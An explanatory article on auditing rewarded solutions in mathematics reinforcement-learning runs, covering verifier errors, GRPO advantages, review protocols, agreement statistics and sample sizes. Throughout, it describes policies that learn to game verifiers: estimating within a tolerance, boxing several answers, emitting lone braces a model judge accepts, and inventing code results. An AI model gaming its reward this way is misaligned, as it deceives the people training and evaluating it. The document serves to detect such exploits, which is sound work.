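# Human audits of high-reward rollouts in mathematics reinforcement learning runs

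## How a mathematics run pays for answers, and how it can pay for wrong ones

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts at a task. A scoring system rates each attempt, and an update makes high-scoring behavior more likely. In mathematics, the score usually comes from an automatic check. A program or a second model compares the final answer in the model's solution with a stored one, and the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The check costs little to run and needs no human, but it accepts some wrong answers, and a model can learn to produce whatever passes the check without solving the problem.

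A human audit is one way to find out whether that has happened. People read a planned sample of the rewarded solutions and record a judgment on each. A run produces too many solutions to read them all. One fairly ordinary configuration, in *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), trains on 256 problems per step with eight attempts at each, for 1,000 steps, which produces about two million solutions. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports more than 100 million over four weeks, for a model trained on mathematics, coding and other tasks. Choosing a useful sample requires some idea of how a wrong answer earns its reward and how that answer then affects training.

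### One problem, eight rollouts

A made-up example problem is to count the whole numbers strictly between 0 and 10,001. The training set stores the correct answer, 10,000, as the reference answer. The policy, which is the model in training, writes several complete solutions, called rollouts. The rollouts for one problem in one step form a group. Eight is a realistic group size. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a study of a small model on grade-school problems, collects 32 groups of eight at every step.

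Suppose three of the eight rollouts answer 10,000. One counts an endpoint by mistake and answers 10,001. The other four count both endpoints and answer 10,002.

The verifier, the program or model that sets the reward, extracts the final answer from each rollout (often from a box that the prompt asks for), normalizes its notation and compares it with the reference answer. Any of these steps can go wrong. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four widely used programs and found that one of them treats two numbers as equal when they differ by no more than one part in ten thousand. If the reference answer is 10,000, that program rewards a rollout that wrongly answers 10,001 but not one that answers 10,002.

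The training algorithm then sets each reward against the rest of the group. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the usual method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which computes an advantage for each rollout $i$ from its reward $r_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so every rewarded rollout has an advantage of +1 and every unrewarded one has −1. All the tokens (word fragments) in a rollout share its advantage. The wrong rollout that was rewarded gets the same advantage as the three correct ones, so the update reinforces all of its text, including the slip about the endpoint.

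The error would have more weight if the verifier had rewarded only the rollout that answered 10,001. The mean reward would then be 0.125, and that rollout would have an advantage of about +2.65, against −0.38 for each of the other seven. In general, a rewarded rollout has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the pass rate, the share of the group that the verifier rewards. A wrong reward therefore has the most weight on problems that the policy can hardly ever solve. Some recipes reduce this effect. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which would lower the single rewarded rollout's advantage to +0.875 but keep it positive. Every advantage falls to zero only when all eight rollouts earn the same reward, and the policy then learns nothing from the group.

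### How each kind of verifier accepts a wrong answer

Rule-based verifiers use hand-written rules to parse answers and check whether they are equivalent to the reference answer. The one in *Olmo 3* (2025), a model with an openly documented recipe, does some basic normalization, compares the result with the reference answer using the algebra library SymPy, and returns 1 or 0. Such verifiers mostly err through false negatives, rejecting correct answers written in notation the rules don't cover. Some of the programs that Xin tested reject a correct answer if a period follows it. The tolerance rule in one program instead causes it to accept wrong answers. That program rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. The other three programs rejected all the off-by-one answers, so the flaw is in one implementation rather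 than in rule-based verifiers generally.

In a model-based verifier, a language model compares the answer with the reference answer and judges whether it is correct. It can recognize that 180 minutes is 3 hours, which a rule may miss. But features of the text unrelated to mathematics can affect its judgment. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a small model specifically to verify answers, and it came to accept a lone opening brace as correct.

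A formal proof checker can still reward a proof that doesn't solve the original problem. The policy writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and Lean's kernel, a small trusted core, checks it mechanically. The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which someone had to translate from the original problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) collects many translations that went wrong. In one combinatorics problem, the translated assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a trivial proof passed the kernel without addressing the combinatorics. Lean's conventions can also make a statement that looks right mean something else. For example, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The audit covered benchmarks rather than training sets, but training on formal versions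 of ordinary problems depends on the same kind of translation.

### Four ways to earn the same 1

A false positive is a rollout that the verifier rewarded even though it does not solve the problem. An exploit is a repeatable way of getting false positives that the model uses more often because of training. The rollout that answered 10,001 is so far only a false positive, because one miscount does not establish a repeatable pattern. With a yes-or-no reward, the following cases on the sample problem all look the same in the log.

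| Case | What happened | Reward | What training could repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | The rollout counts properly and answers 10,000 | 1 | The way of counting |
| Chance verifier error | The rollout answers 500; a model-based verifier with some randomness in its verdicts accepts it once and would reject it on a rerun | 1 | Nothing that reliably pays |
| Wrong reference answer | The training set stores 10,002 by mistake, and the rollout answers 10,002 | 1 | That answer to that problem, perhaps also the miscount behind it |
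| Exploit | On problems with large answers the policy has taken to estimating, and lands within the tolerance | 1 | Estimating, wherever the answer is large |

Within its group, a wrong reference answer rewards the rollouts that match it and gives nothing to those that correctly answer 10,000, so the update makes the correct rollouts less likely. The harm is limited because the policy cannot add wrong entries to the training set. It can only learn to give the wrong answer when that problem recurs, or learn a mistake that also happens to match the stored answers to other problems.

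### Why training spreads only what can be repeated

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, separate random errors, which strike regardless of what the rollout contains, from systematic ones, which depend on the problem and on something in the output. The algebra for random errors is short, and Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, set it out. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that the verifier pays a wrong rollout and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a correct one. A wrong rollout then earns $\rho^+$ on average and a correct one $1-\rho^-$. Subtracting the group mean cancels whatever all rollouts have in common, which leaves the gap:

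$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If a wrong rollout has a 10% chance of being rewarded and a correct one has a 20% chance of being rejected, $J$ is 0.7. Training still favors correct answers, but at 70% of the strength it would have without these errors. Under a fixed training budget, this can produce a worse final model, but it doesn't favor any particular wrong behavior.

Systematic errors are another matter, because there the content of the rollout earns the payment. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the spread of any trait of the output with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Let $s$ be 1 for a rollout that has the trait and 0 otherwise, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training step changes the rollout's probability. The share of rollouts with the trait then changes by

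$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

To illustrate the equation, suppose the eight rollouts represent everything the policy would write for the problem, and one training step makes rewarded rollouts 10% more likely and unrewarded ones 10% less likely. Answers of 10,001 rise from 12.5% of the output to 13.75%, and correct answers rise by the same factor, from 37.5% to 41.25%, while answers of 10,002 become less common. The covariance is also zero when no rollout has the trait, so training cannot amplify a trick that the policy never produces. Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model doing arithmetic with misleading hints in the prompt, and it closely tracked how much the model came to follow wrong hints.

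Huang and colleagues trained a policy against an off-the-shelf judge that simple tricks could fool in direct tests, yet they saw no sign of exploitation during the whole run. They suspect that their policy was too weak to find the tricks. If so, a stronger policy might find them, and a run with no visible exploitation is poor evidence that the verifier is sound.

Once a policy finds a trick, the effect on its true accuracy depends on the trick. Egashira and colleagues trained policies to add and subtract long decimals, using a verifier that they deliberately made reward any output containing a chosen word, as well as correct answers. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly sound arithmetic, and true accuracy rose for a while and then stalled. When the word was "python", the model began writing code that nobody ran, followed by an invented result, and true accuracy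 fell almost to zero.

To explain the difference, they averaged the advantages that a perfect verifier would have given to the outputs containing the trigger. If that average was negative and the trigger was common at the start, training collapsed. If the average was positive and the trigger was common, training plateaued. Rare triggers with a negative average mostly faded away, while rare ones with a positive average could still spread because they appeared in correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi also note that in these experiments the policy did not exploit an error that occurred only half the time.

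Another of the runs shows why learning plateaued. Its verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, like the tolerance rule above but far looser, and by about step 50 it was rewarding nearly every wrong rollout. When every rollout in a group gets a 1, all their advantages are zero, so learning stopped. When the team halved the accepted range, keeping only the part on one side of the right answer, the verifier made fewer errors at the start but the outcome was worse, so a low error rate measured before the run is weak reassurance. These results come from two small models, one arithmetic task and artificial errors, so the exact pattern may not carry over to natural verifiers. The asymmetry between random and repeatable errors probably does, because it follows from how the advantage works.

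In a real network, correct and incorrect rollouts need not grow in step as they did in the worked example, because they share parameters and an update that favors one text shifts the others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive when the wrong share of the paid rollouts increases. They assume an idealized, continuous form of training, and a verifier that never rejects a correct answer. Write $\bar{s}$ for the direction in parameter space that makes a type of rollout more likely, with $G$ for correct ones, $H$ for paid wrong ones and $N$ for rejected ones, and let $q$ be the wrong share of the paid rollouts. That share grows exactly when

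$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)^\top(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

The term with $q$ is never negative, and it grows as wrong rollouts make up a larger share of the rewarded ones, so an exploit partly reinforces itself. The other term can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that make correct rollouts more likely relative to rejected ones also make rewarded errors more likely relative to correct rollouts. When it is negative enough, learning the real skill displaces the exploit.

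### Why the reward curve cannot settle it

Two runs can have identical reward curves, with average reward climbing from 0.40 to 0.70, but differ in how many of their rewarded rollouts are correct. In one run, every rewarded rollout might be correct throughout. In the other, correct rollouts might fall from 35% to 30% of the total while rewarded wrong ones rise from 5% to 40%. Average reward is the sum of these two shares, so it doesn't show the split between them.

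Moya and colleagues prove a stronger version. With the verifier fixed, the complete training record, including every prompt, rollout, verdict and gradient, has the same probability distribution whether all the rewarded rollouts are right or some are wrong, because correctness affects the computation only through the verdict. Any monitor that uses only this record will therefore flag a run with false positives exactly as often as a run without them.

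The theorem applies to a record that contains the text of the rollouts but no independent information about which answers are right. A sudden jump in the reward curve can still raise suspicion, but confirming it takes outside information. In one run, Huang and colleagues saw training reward surge at around iteration 450. They could tell the surge was spurious because they had a separate model, GPT-4o, grade answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint.

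A person who can do the mathematics can also check the grading independently, provided they can see the problem, the rollout, the extracted answer and the reference answer. If the extracted answer is 10,001, the reference answer is 10,000 and the reward is 1, they can see immediately that the comparison is faulty. If the rollout's reasoning leads to one number and the extracted answer is another, the extraction failed. This can happen with a grader like the one in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, which takes the answer from either the box or the final line. A wrong reference answer is harder to catch when it matches the extracted answer, because the reader has to solve the problem to notice that both are wrong. For a formal proof, the reader needs the original problem next to the formal statement to check that they mean the same thing.

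A reader cannot tell from a single rollout whether a false positive was chance or an exploit. Rerunning the verifier on the same text can show that the verdict was luck. To learn whether the policy repeatedly makes the error, the reader has to check rollouts from other problems and from earlier in the run.

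## What a reviewer decides about each rollout

A single rollout cannot establish an exploit, so the reviewer decides only whether the rollout solves the problem and, if it doesn't, why the verifier rewarded it. The record has to include the problem, the rollout's full text, the extracted answer, the reference answer, the verdict and the rule that produced the verdict. The rule matters because some verifiers can reach a verdict in more than one way. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), a study of training on textbook proofs, scores two of its benchmarks with a rule-based parser and sends whatever the parser cannot resolve to a language model. A reviewer who finds a wrong answer marked correct under such a scheme needs to know whether the parser or the language model accepted it.

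### Judging before looking at the verdict

The reviewer should open the record in stages, starting with the problem and the rollout's text. They work out whether the final answer is right, then write down their judgment and their confidence in it. Next they look at the extracted answer and the reference answer, and last at the verdict and the rule that produced it. If the verdict contradicts their judgment, they trace the disagreement through extraction, normalization and comparison to find the step that caused it.

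Sometimes the cause is a false negative, in which case the reviewer's judgment stands. *TinyV* (2025), which catalogs false negatives, gives an example where the reference answer, "f(x) = 2 x", and the model's answer, "f(x)=2x", differ only in spacing.

If an audit covers only high-reward rollouts, reviewers know that the verifier accepted all of them. Hiding the verdict therefore only works if the sample also includes some rejected rollouts, preferably for the same problems, and reviewers cannot tell which are which. This adds reading, but the rejected rollouts also give a rough idea of how often the verifier rejects good work.

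The experiments that support this order of work come from other fields. In a radiology study, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), people who recorded a provisional decision before seeing an AI system's opinion agreed with the system less often and took no longer. They agreed less often even when the system was right, so the procedure makes judgments more independent but not necessarily more accurate.

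In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowd workers tag passages from community conversations by theme, some with GPT-4's suggested tags in view and some without. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines missed and spurious tags and is 1 when perfect, was 0.47 against the tags of workers who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against the tags of workers who had seen them. Showing reviewers the verifier's verdict before they judge a rollout could similarly inflate the verifier's measured accuracy, although tagging themes is more subjective than checking mathematics.

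In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people a task with definite answers: checking emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants caught 82% of the figures with slips such as confused digits, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions in the instructions. Everyone saw a suggested figure, so the experiment cannot show how many of these errors people would have caught unaided. If mathematics is similar, reviewers will miss misapplied theorems more often than arithmetic slips.

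In the same experiment, half the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong than the other half did, so they missed more real errors but also raised fewer false alarms. A review form that requires an explanation only for a "wrong" label creates the same incentive to avoid that label. In the textbook-proof study, annotators give a short justification and a confidence rating with every label, which removes part of the imbalance. Rejecting a solution still takes more work, because the annotator must also locate the first error.

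When to reveal the reference answer is less clear. The textbook-proof study and *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking solutions step by step, both give annotators a reference solution from the start and tell them to accept any other valid approach. Showing the reference first is reasonable when someone has already vetted it, as a mathematician with a PhD had done for all 300 problems in the textbook-proof study. References in a large training set usually haven't been checked this way, and a reviewer who sees 10,002 first is more likely to convince themselves it is correct. Holding the reference back means more work for the reviewer, who must then solve the problem. If that is too hard, they can open the reference early and record that they did.

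### Six labels

A small set of labels covers most of what reviewers find. All the rollouts in these invented examples earned a reward of 1.

| Label | Example | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Add the first 20 odd numbers. The rollout squares 20 and answers 400. | Nowhere |
| Wrong but paid | Compute 7⁵. The rollout answers 16,806. The right answer is 16,807, and the verifier's tolerance covers the difference. | The comparison rule |
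| Several answers at once | Find the positive solution of x² − x − 6 = 0. The final box holds "−2, 3", and the verifier reads only the last number. | The extraction rule |
| Right answer, unsound reasoning | How many primes lie between 20 and 30? The rollout lists 23 and 27 and answers 2. The primes are 23 and 29. | Other rollouts with the same flaw |
| Wrong reference answer | How many diagonals does a hexagon have? The right answer is 9. The training set stores 15, which also counts the sides, and the rollout answers 15. | Every rollout for this problem |
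| Ambiguous problem | How many rectangles with whole-number sides have area 12? The rollout gives the stored answer, 6, by counting 3 × 4 and 4 × 3 separately. An answer of 3 is just as defensible. | The problem's wording |

More than one label can fit a rollout, so reviewers need an agreed order for checking them. It makes sense to check the problem and its reference answer first, because a defect in either affects every rollout in the group. When an adjudicator in the textbook-proof study finds that a problem is invalid, the protocol drops it for all models and recomputes the scores. An audit of a training run should count such problems separately instead of discarding them, because the policy trained on them.

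Offering several answers deserves its own label because it can work on many unrelated problems. A policy with two candidate values can put both in the box and receive the reward if either matches. The label applies only to the final answer, so it doesn't cover a rollout that tries −2, rejects it and finishes with 3. It also doesn't cover a rollout that lists both solutions when the problem asks for all of them.

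Unsound reasoning is the hardest label to apply consistently. Researchers who study it often call correct answers reached this way false positives too, but they should be counted separately, because the verifier compared the answers correctly and a better comparison rule would change nothing. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from a model trained on final-answer rewards. In the problem, a point goes through the same series of reflections and shifts six times, and the task is to find where it started. The model undid two rounds but treated this as undoing all six. Any two rounds return the point to where it was, so the answer was still correct, and a reviewer who compared only final answers would have passed the solution.

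Mang and colleagues had four annotators read 680 solutions, four for each of 170 problems, and sort the unsound ones into six kinds. A language model drafted the categories, and the researchers revised them using the explanations annotators gave when they chose "Other". The most common kind, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 21 cases were what the paper calls miracle steps, where a muddled derivation suddenly produces the correct expression.

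Reviewers must choose how strictly to judge the reasoning, and published schemes differ. Mang and colleagues count a solution as unsound if it finds x = −5 instead of 5, even when the problem asks only for |x|. The criteria in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) count missing steps and conceptual errors but let annotators overlook minor mistakes that leave the final answer unchanged, so the same solution could pass. Two audits can therefore report different rates of unsound reasoning for the same rollouts. For finding exploits, the useful test is probably whether the flaw could recur. A habit of checking three small cases and then asserting the general rule will keep earning reward, unlike a sign error that cancels by luck.

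Reviewers also need the option of not judging a rollout. Mang and colleagues discarded one geometry problem because it depended on a missing diagram, and four more because the annotators lacked the expertise or could not be sure they understood the solution. The missing diagram is a defect in the problem, but the other four problems may have been good, and labeling them ambiguous would make the training data look worse than it is.

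### Why a first count needs correcting

Even a careful first pass can be badly wrong, and the best-documented case comes from code. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on short Python tasks and rewarded any program that passed the task's original tests, usually about three. As a stricter check, Zhang used roughly a hundred extra tests per task from a separate project. For the first model, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the extra tests. These were only suspected false positives, because an extra test can also be wrong.

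Zhang first checked two samples by hand. In the first, 8 of 24 verdicts depended on quirks of the tests. The second contained 20 programs already classed as truly wrong, and closer evidence overturned 6 of those verdicts. Zhang then stopped sampling and classified all 2,821 programs under written rules. Each rule specifies which failures on a given task are the fault of the tests. A human adjudicator signed each rule, and that signature covers every program classified under it.

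Several of the faults have counterparts in mathematics. One task is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. A bug in the reference program gave 48 of the 102 extra tests wrong expected outputs, such as 0 for "Aaa", when the answer is 1. The equivalent in a mathematics run is a wrong reference answer. Another task is to check whether the brackets in an expression balance, and one test uses an empty string, which the task description never mentions. Of the 81 suspected programs for that task, 60 failed only that test, and Zhang excused them. The other 21 also failed other tests and stayed on the list. Similarly, a reviewer shouldn't excuse an answer to an ambiguous mathematics problem if it is wrong on every reading.

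The share of truly wrong programs was 68.84% under the first signed rules. It fell to 59.91% as Zhang corrected the rules and ended at 47.57%, or 1,342 programs, after about 600 had come off the list. The share could only fall, because a new rule could only excuse programs, but the size of the drop is sobering. Without any rules, the count would have been 2,694, about twice the final count.

The final figure isn't certain either. Finding more faults in the tests would lower it further, while an overgenerous rule would have made it too low. Zhang gives a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%, which is wide because the programs cluster by task. The interval doesn't cover mistakes in the rules. One person made all the rulings, so we don't know how often a second adjudicator would have disagreed.

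Because of this clustering, the truly wrong share also depends on whether it is averaged over tasks or programs. Averaged over tasks, it was about 81%. Most of the suspects on a typical task really were wrong, but some tasks with faulty tests contributed many suspects that weren't. The same can happen in a mathematics audit, because one bad reference answer affects every rollout for its problem. Reporting the number of problems alongside the number of rollouts would reveal such clustering, and it makes sense to recheck the problems with the most suspects first.

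A first count of rewarded errors in mathematics is therefore provisional. If the suspected errors come from a stricter second verifier, as they did here, the count will probably fall as reviewers find bad references and ambiguous wording. The size of the drop could be quite different from the one here, since a mathematics problem usually has one stored answer rather than a set of tests. Corrections can also raise the count when reviewers start from all the rewarded rollouts and trust the reference answers, because they will have passed wrong answers that match wrong references.

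When every rollout contradicts the reference answer, the reviewer has good reason to solve the problem again. Zhang found that this pattern alone doesn't show the reference answer is wrong, because five separate training runs can share the same mistaken convention.

### Two reviewers and Cohen's kappa

Having a second reviewer label the same rollouts shows whether the labels depend on the reviewer. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) used human labels for 5,556 rollouts from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, mainly to compare the accuracy of several verifiers. Two annotators saw the problem, the rollout's answer and the reference answer, and marked the rollout's answer as correct or not. They agreed on all 200 rollouts used to measure agreement.

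Xin finds this level of agreement higher than expected, since people can disagree about whether two differently written expressions count as the same answer. The paper suggests that a similar background, shared conventions or poorly separated sessions could have contributed. It also describes two annotators reviewing every rollout, but only a 200-rollout subset that both labeled, so it is unclear how many of the 5,556 labels rest on one person's judgment. Even if the 200 were chosen at random, finding no disagreements among them would be consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 1.5%, or some 80 rollouts in the full set.

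Part of the explanation may be that the task was narrow. The annotators could see the reference answer, so they mostly had to decide whether two expressions were equal. They did not have to assess the reasoning or check whether the reference was right, which are decisions reviewers are more likely to disagree on.

Raw agreement can mislead because two people who label carelessly will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the share of items on which two reviewers agree, and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own overall rate of "correct" and "wrong" but assigned the labels at random. Then

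$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the textbook-proof study, a second annotator labeled 180 of 600 solutions without seeing the first annotator's labels. The two annotators agreed on 89.4% of those solutions. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.771. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 54%.

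The correction matters much more when nearly everything gets the same label, as it will in most samples of high-reward rollouts. Suppose two reviewers read the same 200 rollouts and each marks 10 as wrong, but only 4 of those are the same. They disagree on 12 rollouts and agree on 188, so $p_o$ is 0.94, which sounds excellent. Chance agreement is

$$p_e = 0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$$

and kappa is only about 0.37. Between them the reviewers flagged 16 rollouts, and they agreed on a quarter of those. If neither had flagged anything, $p_e$ would be 1 and kappa would be undefined, so a double-labeled sample needs to include some rollouts that are likely to be wrong.

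Agreement also depends on the material. *MathDebugger* (2025), a collection of flawed questions and answers, reports Fleiss' kappa, a related measure that also works for more than two reviewers. For correct-or-not labels, kappa was at least 0.87 on simple problems and at least 0.72 on challenging ones, but it was 0.69 for recognizing that a challenging question contradicts itself. Reviewers also agree more readily that a solution is wrong than on where it goes wrong. When both annotators in the textbook-proof study rejected a solution, they picked the same first faulty step only 52.8% of the time, though they were within one step of each other in 76.9% of cases. An audit's counts of the causes of failure are therefore likely to be less reliable than its count of failures.

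None of these statistics can detect an error that both reviewers make. Anything both reviewers see beforehand can push them toward the same mistake and raise kappa. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, all five readers of a passage endorsed 8% of GPT-4's suggested tags when they worked without suggestions, and 38% when the interface had already highlighted them. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement may overstate quality when annotators have all seen the same suggestions. A verifier's verdict and an unchecked reference answer are both suggestions of this kind.

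The two reviewers should therefore work without seeing the verdict or each other's labels. The textbook-proof study also hides which model wrote the solution and how it was trained. An audit should hide the training step too, because a reviewer who has heard that something odd happened at step 450 will read rollouts from step 460 differently. A third person then settles disagreements under rules fixed in advance. In the textbook-proof study, that person also rules on every solution that an annotator called unjudgeable or labeled with low confidence, which catches some cases where two unsure people agreed. The file should keep the original labels alongside the final ones, because kappa must be calculated from the labels assigned before any discussion.

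## Sampling by reward, and how rare an exploit it can find

The simplest way to choose rollouts for reviewers is to draw them at random from all those the verifier rewarded during a stretch of training. Nobody has to guess in advance what an exploit looks like, so this method can find one that no one has thought of. But an exploit has to be fairly common before a sample small enough to read is likely to include it.

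### How many rollouts to read

Let $p$ be the base rate, the share of rollouts in the pool that are exploits. One random draw misses with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent draws all miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, that probability has to be 0.05 or less, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The table gives the number of readings needed for a 95% chance in each case. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, this number is always close to 3 divided by the base rate.

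| Base rate | One hit | One hit, if the reviewer recognizes 70% of exploits | Three hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 85 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 | about 6,300 |

If a reviewer recognizes only 70% of exploits, $0.7p$ replaces $p$ in the formula. The 70% is an assumption and may be too high for subtle exploits. Reviewers who caught only 31%, as people did with the definition errors in the emissions experiment, would need to read 965 rollouts at a base rate of 1%.

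The last column matters because reviewers need several cases of the same trick before they can suspect a pattern.

If reviewers who never miss an exploit read 299 rollouts and find none, they can rule out a base rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. They can't rule out a rate of 0.1%, because at that rate they would still find none about three times in four. In a run that rewards a million rollouts, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 exploits.

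### Turning a verifier's error rate into a share of the rewards

To plan a sample, a team needs a rough idea of the base rate. An exploit is one kind of false positive, so the share of rewarded rollouts that are wrong for any reason puts a ceiling on it. Published figures often give something else, the false-positive rate $\rho^+$, which is the share of wrong rollouts that the verifier accepts. The conversion needs the policy's accuracy $a$ and the rate $\rho^-$ at which the verifier rejects correct rollouts. The wrong share of the rewarded rollouts is then

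$$q = \frac{(1-a)\,\rho^+}{(1-a)\,\rho^+ + a\,(1-\rho^-)}$$

The top of the fraction counts wrong rollouts that earn a reward, and the bottom counts all rollouts that do.

Gupta and Joshi report a measurement by Cai and colleagues in which a language model judged answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. The share of its rewards that would be wrong is a different figure, which depends heavily on how good the policy is.

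| Policy's accuracy | Wrong share of rewarded rollouts |
|---|---|
| 5% | 88% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 80% | 9% |
| 95% | 2% |

The same judge would look tolerable on easy problems and hopeless on hard ones even if its error rates were the same on both, which they may not be. At the 50% line, a reviewer should find a false positive within the first few rollouts they read. Most of the false positives would be ordinary mistakes by the judge, and an exploit that made up 1% of the rewards would be hard to pick out among them.

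Some papers directly measure the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) used a model as a verifier. It looked for errors in solutions to olympiad problems, without a reference answer, and accepted a solution when it found none. Before any reinforcement learning, 46.3% of the accepted solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model were wrong, as were 44.4% of those from an 8-billion-parameter model. The verifier accepted 87.5% of the smaller model's wrong solutions (its false-positive rate). These figures imply that about 49% of all that model's solutions were wrong, so the verifier filtered out very few errors. Xu and colleagues respond by training only on the rejections, which were nearly always right.

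Judging without a reference answer is sometimes more accurate. In *RIDE* (2025), a paper on rewriting mathematics problems to make them harder, GPT-5-mini judged a small mathematics model's answers to 2,000 questions. Only about 2% of the answers it accepted were wrong. The other reported scores imply that roughly 64% of the answers were correct and that GPT-5-mini accepted about 3% of the wrong ones.

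Rule-based verifiers do better still on ordinary outputs. Huang and colleagues built a test set of 8,000 responses, 2,000 for each of four training datasets, and ran three common rule-based verifiers on the responses written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong model. All three had a precision above 99%, meaning that less than 1% of the responses they accepted were wrong. In the MATH-500 measurement, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers.

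GPT-4o supplied the labels behind the 99% figure by comparing each response with the stored answer, so a response that matched a wrong stored answer counted as correct. Two people checked its labels on 1,000 examples and mostly agreed (kappa 0.93), but they also judged against the stored answer. Even so, a team with a rule-based verifier should expect to find few false positives in its first random audit. If less than 1% of accepted responses are wrong, a sample of 299 would contain fewer than three false positives on average, not counting those caused by wrong stored answers.

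### Why a rate measured before training can go out of date

All these figures describe a fixed set of outputs. Training moves the outputs toward whatever the verifier accepts, so the rate of a systematic error can rise during a run.

The two measurements can differ widely, as they did for the verifier that Huang and colleagues trained themselves. Before the run, it looked better than the model they started from. On answers that the rules had rejected, its precision was 0.73, up from 0.68, and it recognized more of the correct ones. Then the policy found that it accepted lone symbols and gibberish. In a separate probe with deliberately bad answers, the verifier accepted 29.5% of those that consisted of an empty symbol such as an opening brace.

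A hypothetical example shows why reading random rollouts before the run would have missed this exploit. Suppose the untrained policy answers with a lone symbol once in 10,000 rollouts and the verifier rewards half of all rollouts. Rewarded symbols then make up about 0.006% of rewarded rollouts, and a 95% chance of finding one requires reading about 51,000 rewarded rollouts. Probing the verifier directly finds the flaw in minutes. Xin tests rule-based verifiers in a similar way, by changing a correct answer's meaning and checking whether the program still accepts it. If it does, that proves a false positive without any human reading. Such probes show what a verifier would accept but not how often a policy writes it, which can go from almost never to almost always during training.

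Whether a run collapses also depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe runs against a model judge in which 5 of 10 random seeds collapsed on MATH problems, mostly onto empty outputs, within about 170 steps. All ten runs started from the same policy and the same judge, so no error rate measured before training could have predicted which five would collapse.

A stronger policy may also write more convincing mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite another result in which a verifier working without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. The result compares different models rather than stages of one training run, so they consider it likely but unproven that static tests understate errors during training.

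Zhang's coding runs are a good counterexample, because the share of false positives was at its long-run level within the first few steps. Over 400 steps it stayed flat in two model families and declined in the third, and it did not grow in a longer run either. The untrained models already wrote the incorrect programs that passed the tests. A rate measured at the start may hold when the policy cannot readily find a better exploit. However, these models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short, and other runs that later went wrong also looked fine at first.

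An audit before training is still worth doing because it gives later audits a baseline. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the verifier's errors on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end. When the counts are small, a difference between audits may be due to chance. If there are three false positives in 300 readings at the start and nine in 300 later, a gap that large arises about one time in seven when the underlying rate hasn't changed. If all nine share a trick that none of the first three used, that is better evidence of a change than the higher count.

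### Eight rollouts of one problem are not eight readings

The sample-size formula assumes independent draws, but rollouts of the same problem tend to go wrong together, most obviously when the reference answer is wrong. Reading all eight rollouts in a group therefore violates the assumption, although it saves work because the reviewer has to solve the problem only once.

Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect. If reviewers read $m$ rollouts per problem, and $r$ is the correlation between errors within a problem, then

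$$D = 1 + (m-1)\,r$$

and $n$ readings carry about as much information as $n/D$ independent ones. Xin estimated this correlation from 24,998 groups of eight rollouts by a small model and got 0.53, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.56. That makes the design effect 4.71, so a group of eight is worth about 1.7 independent readings.

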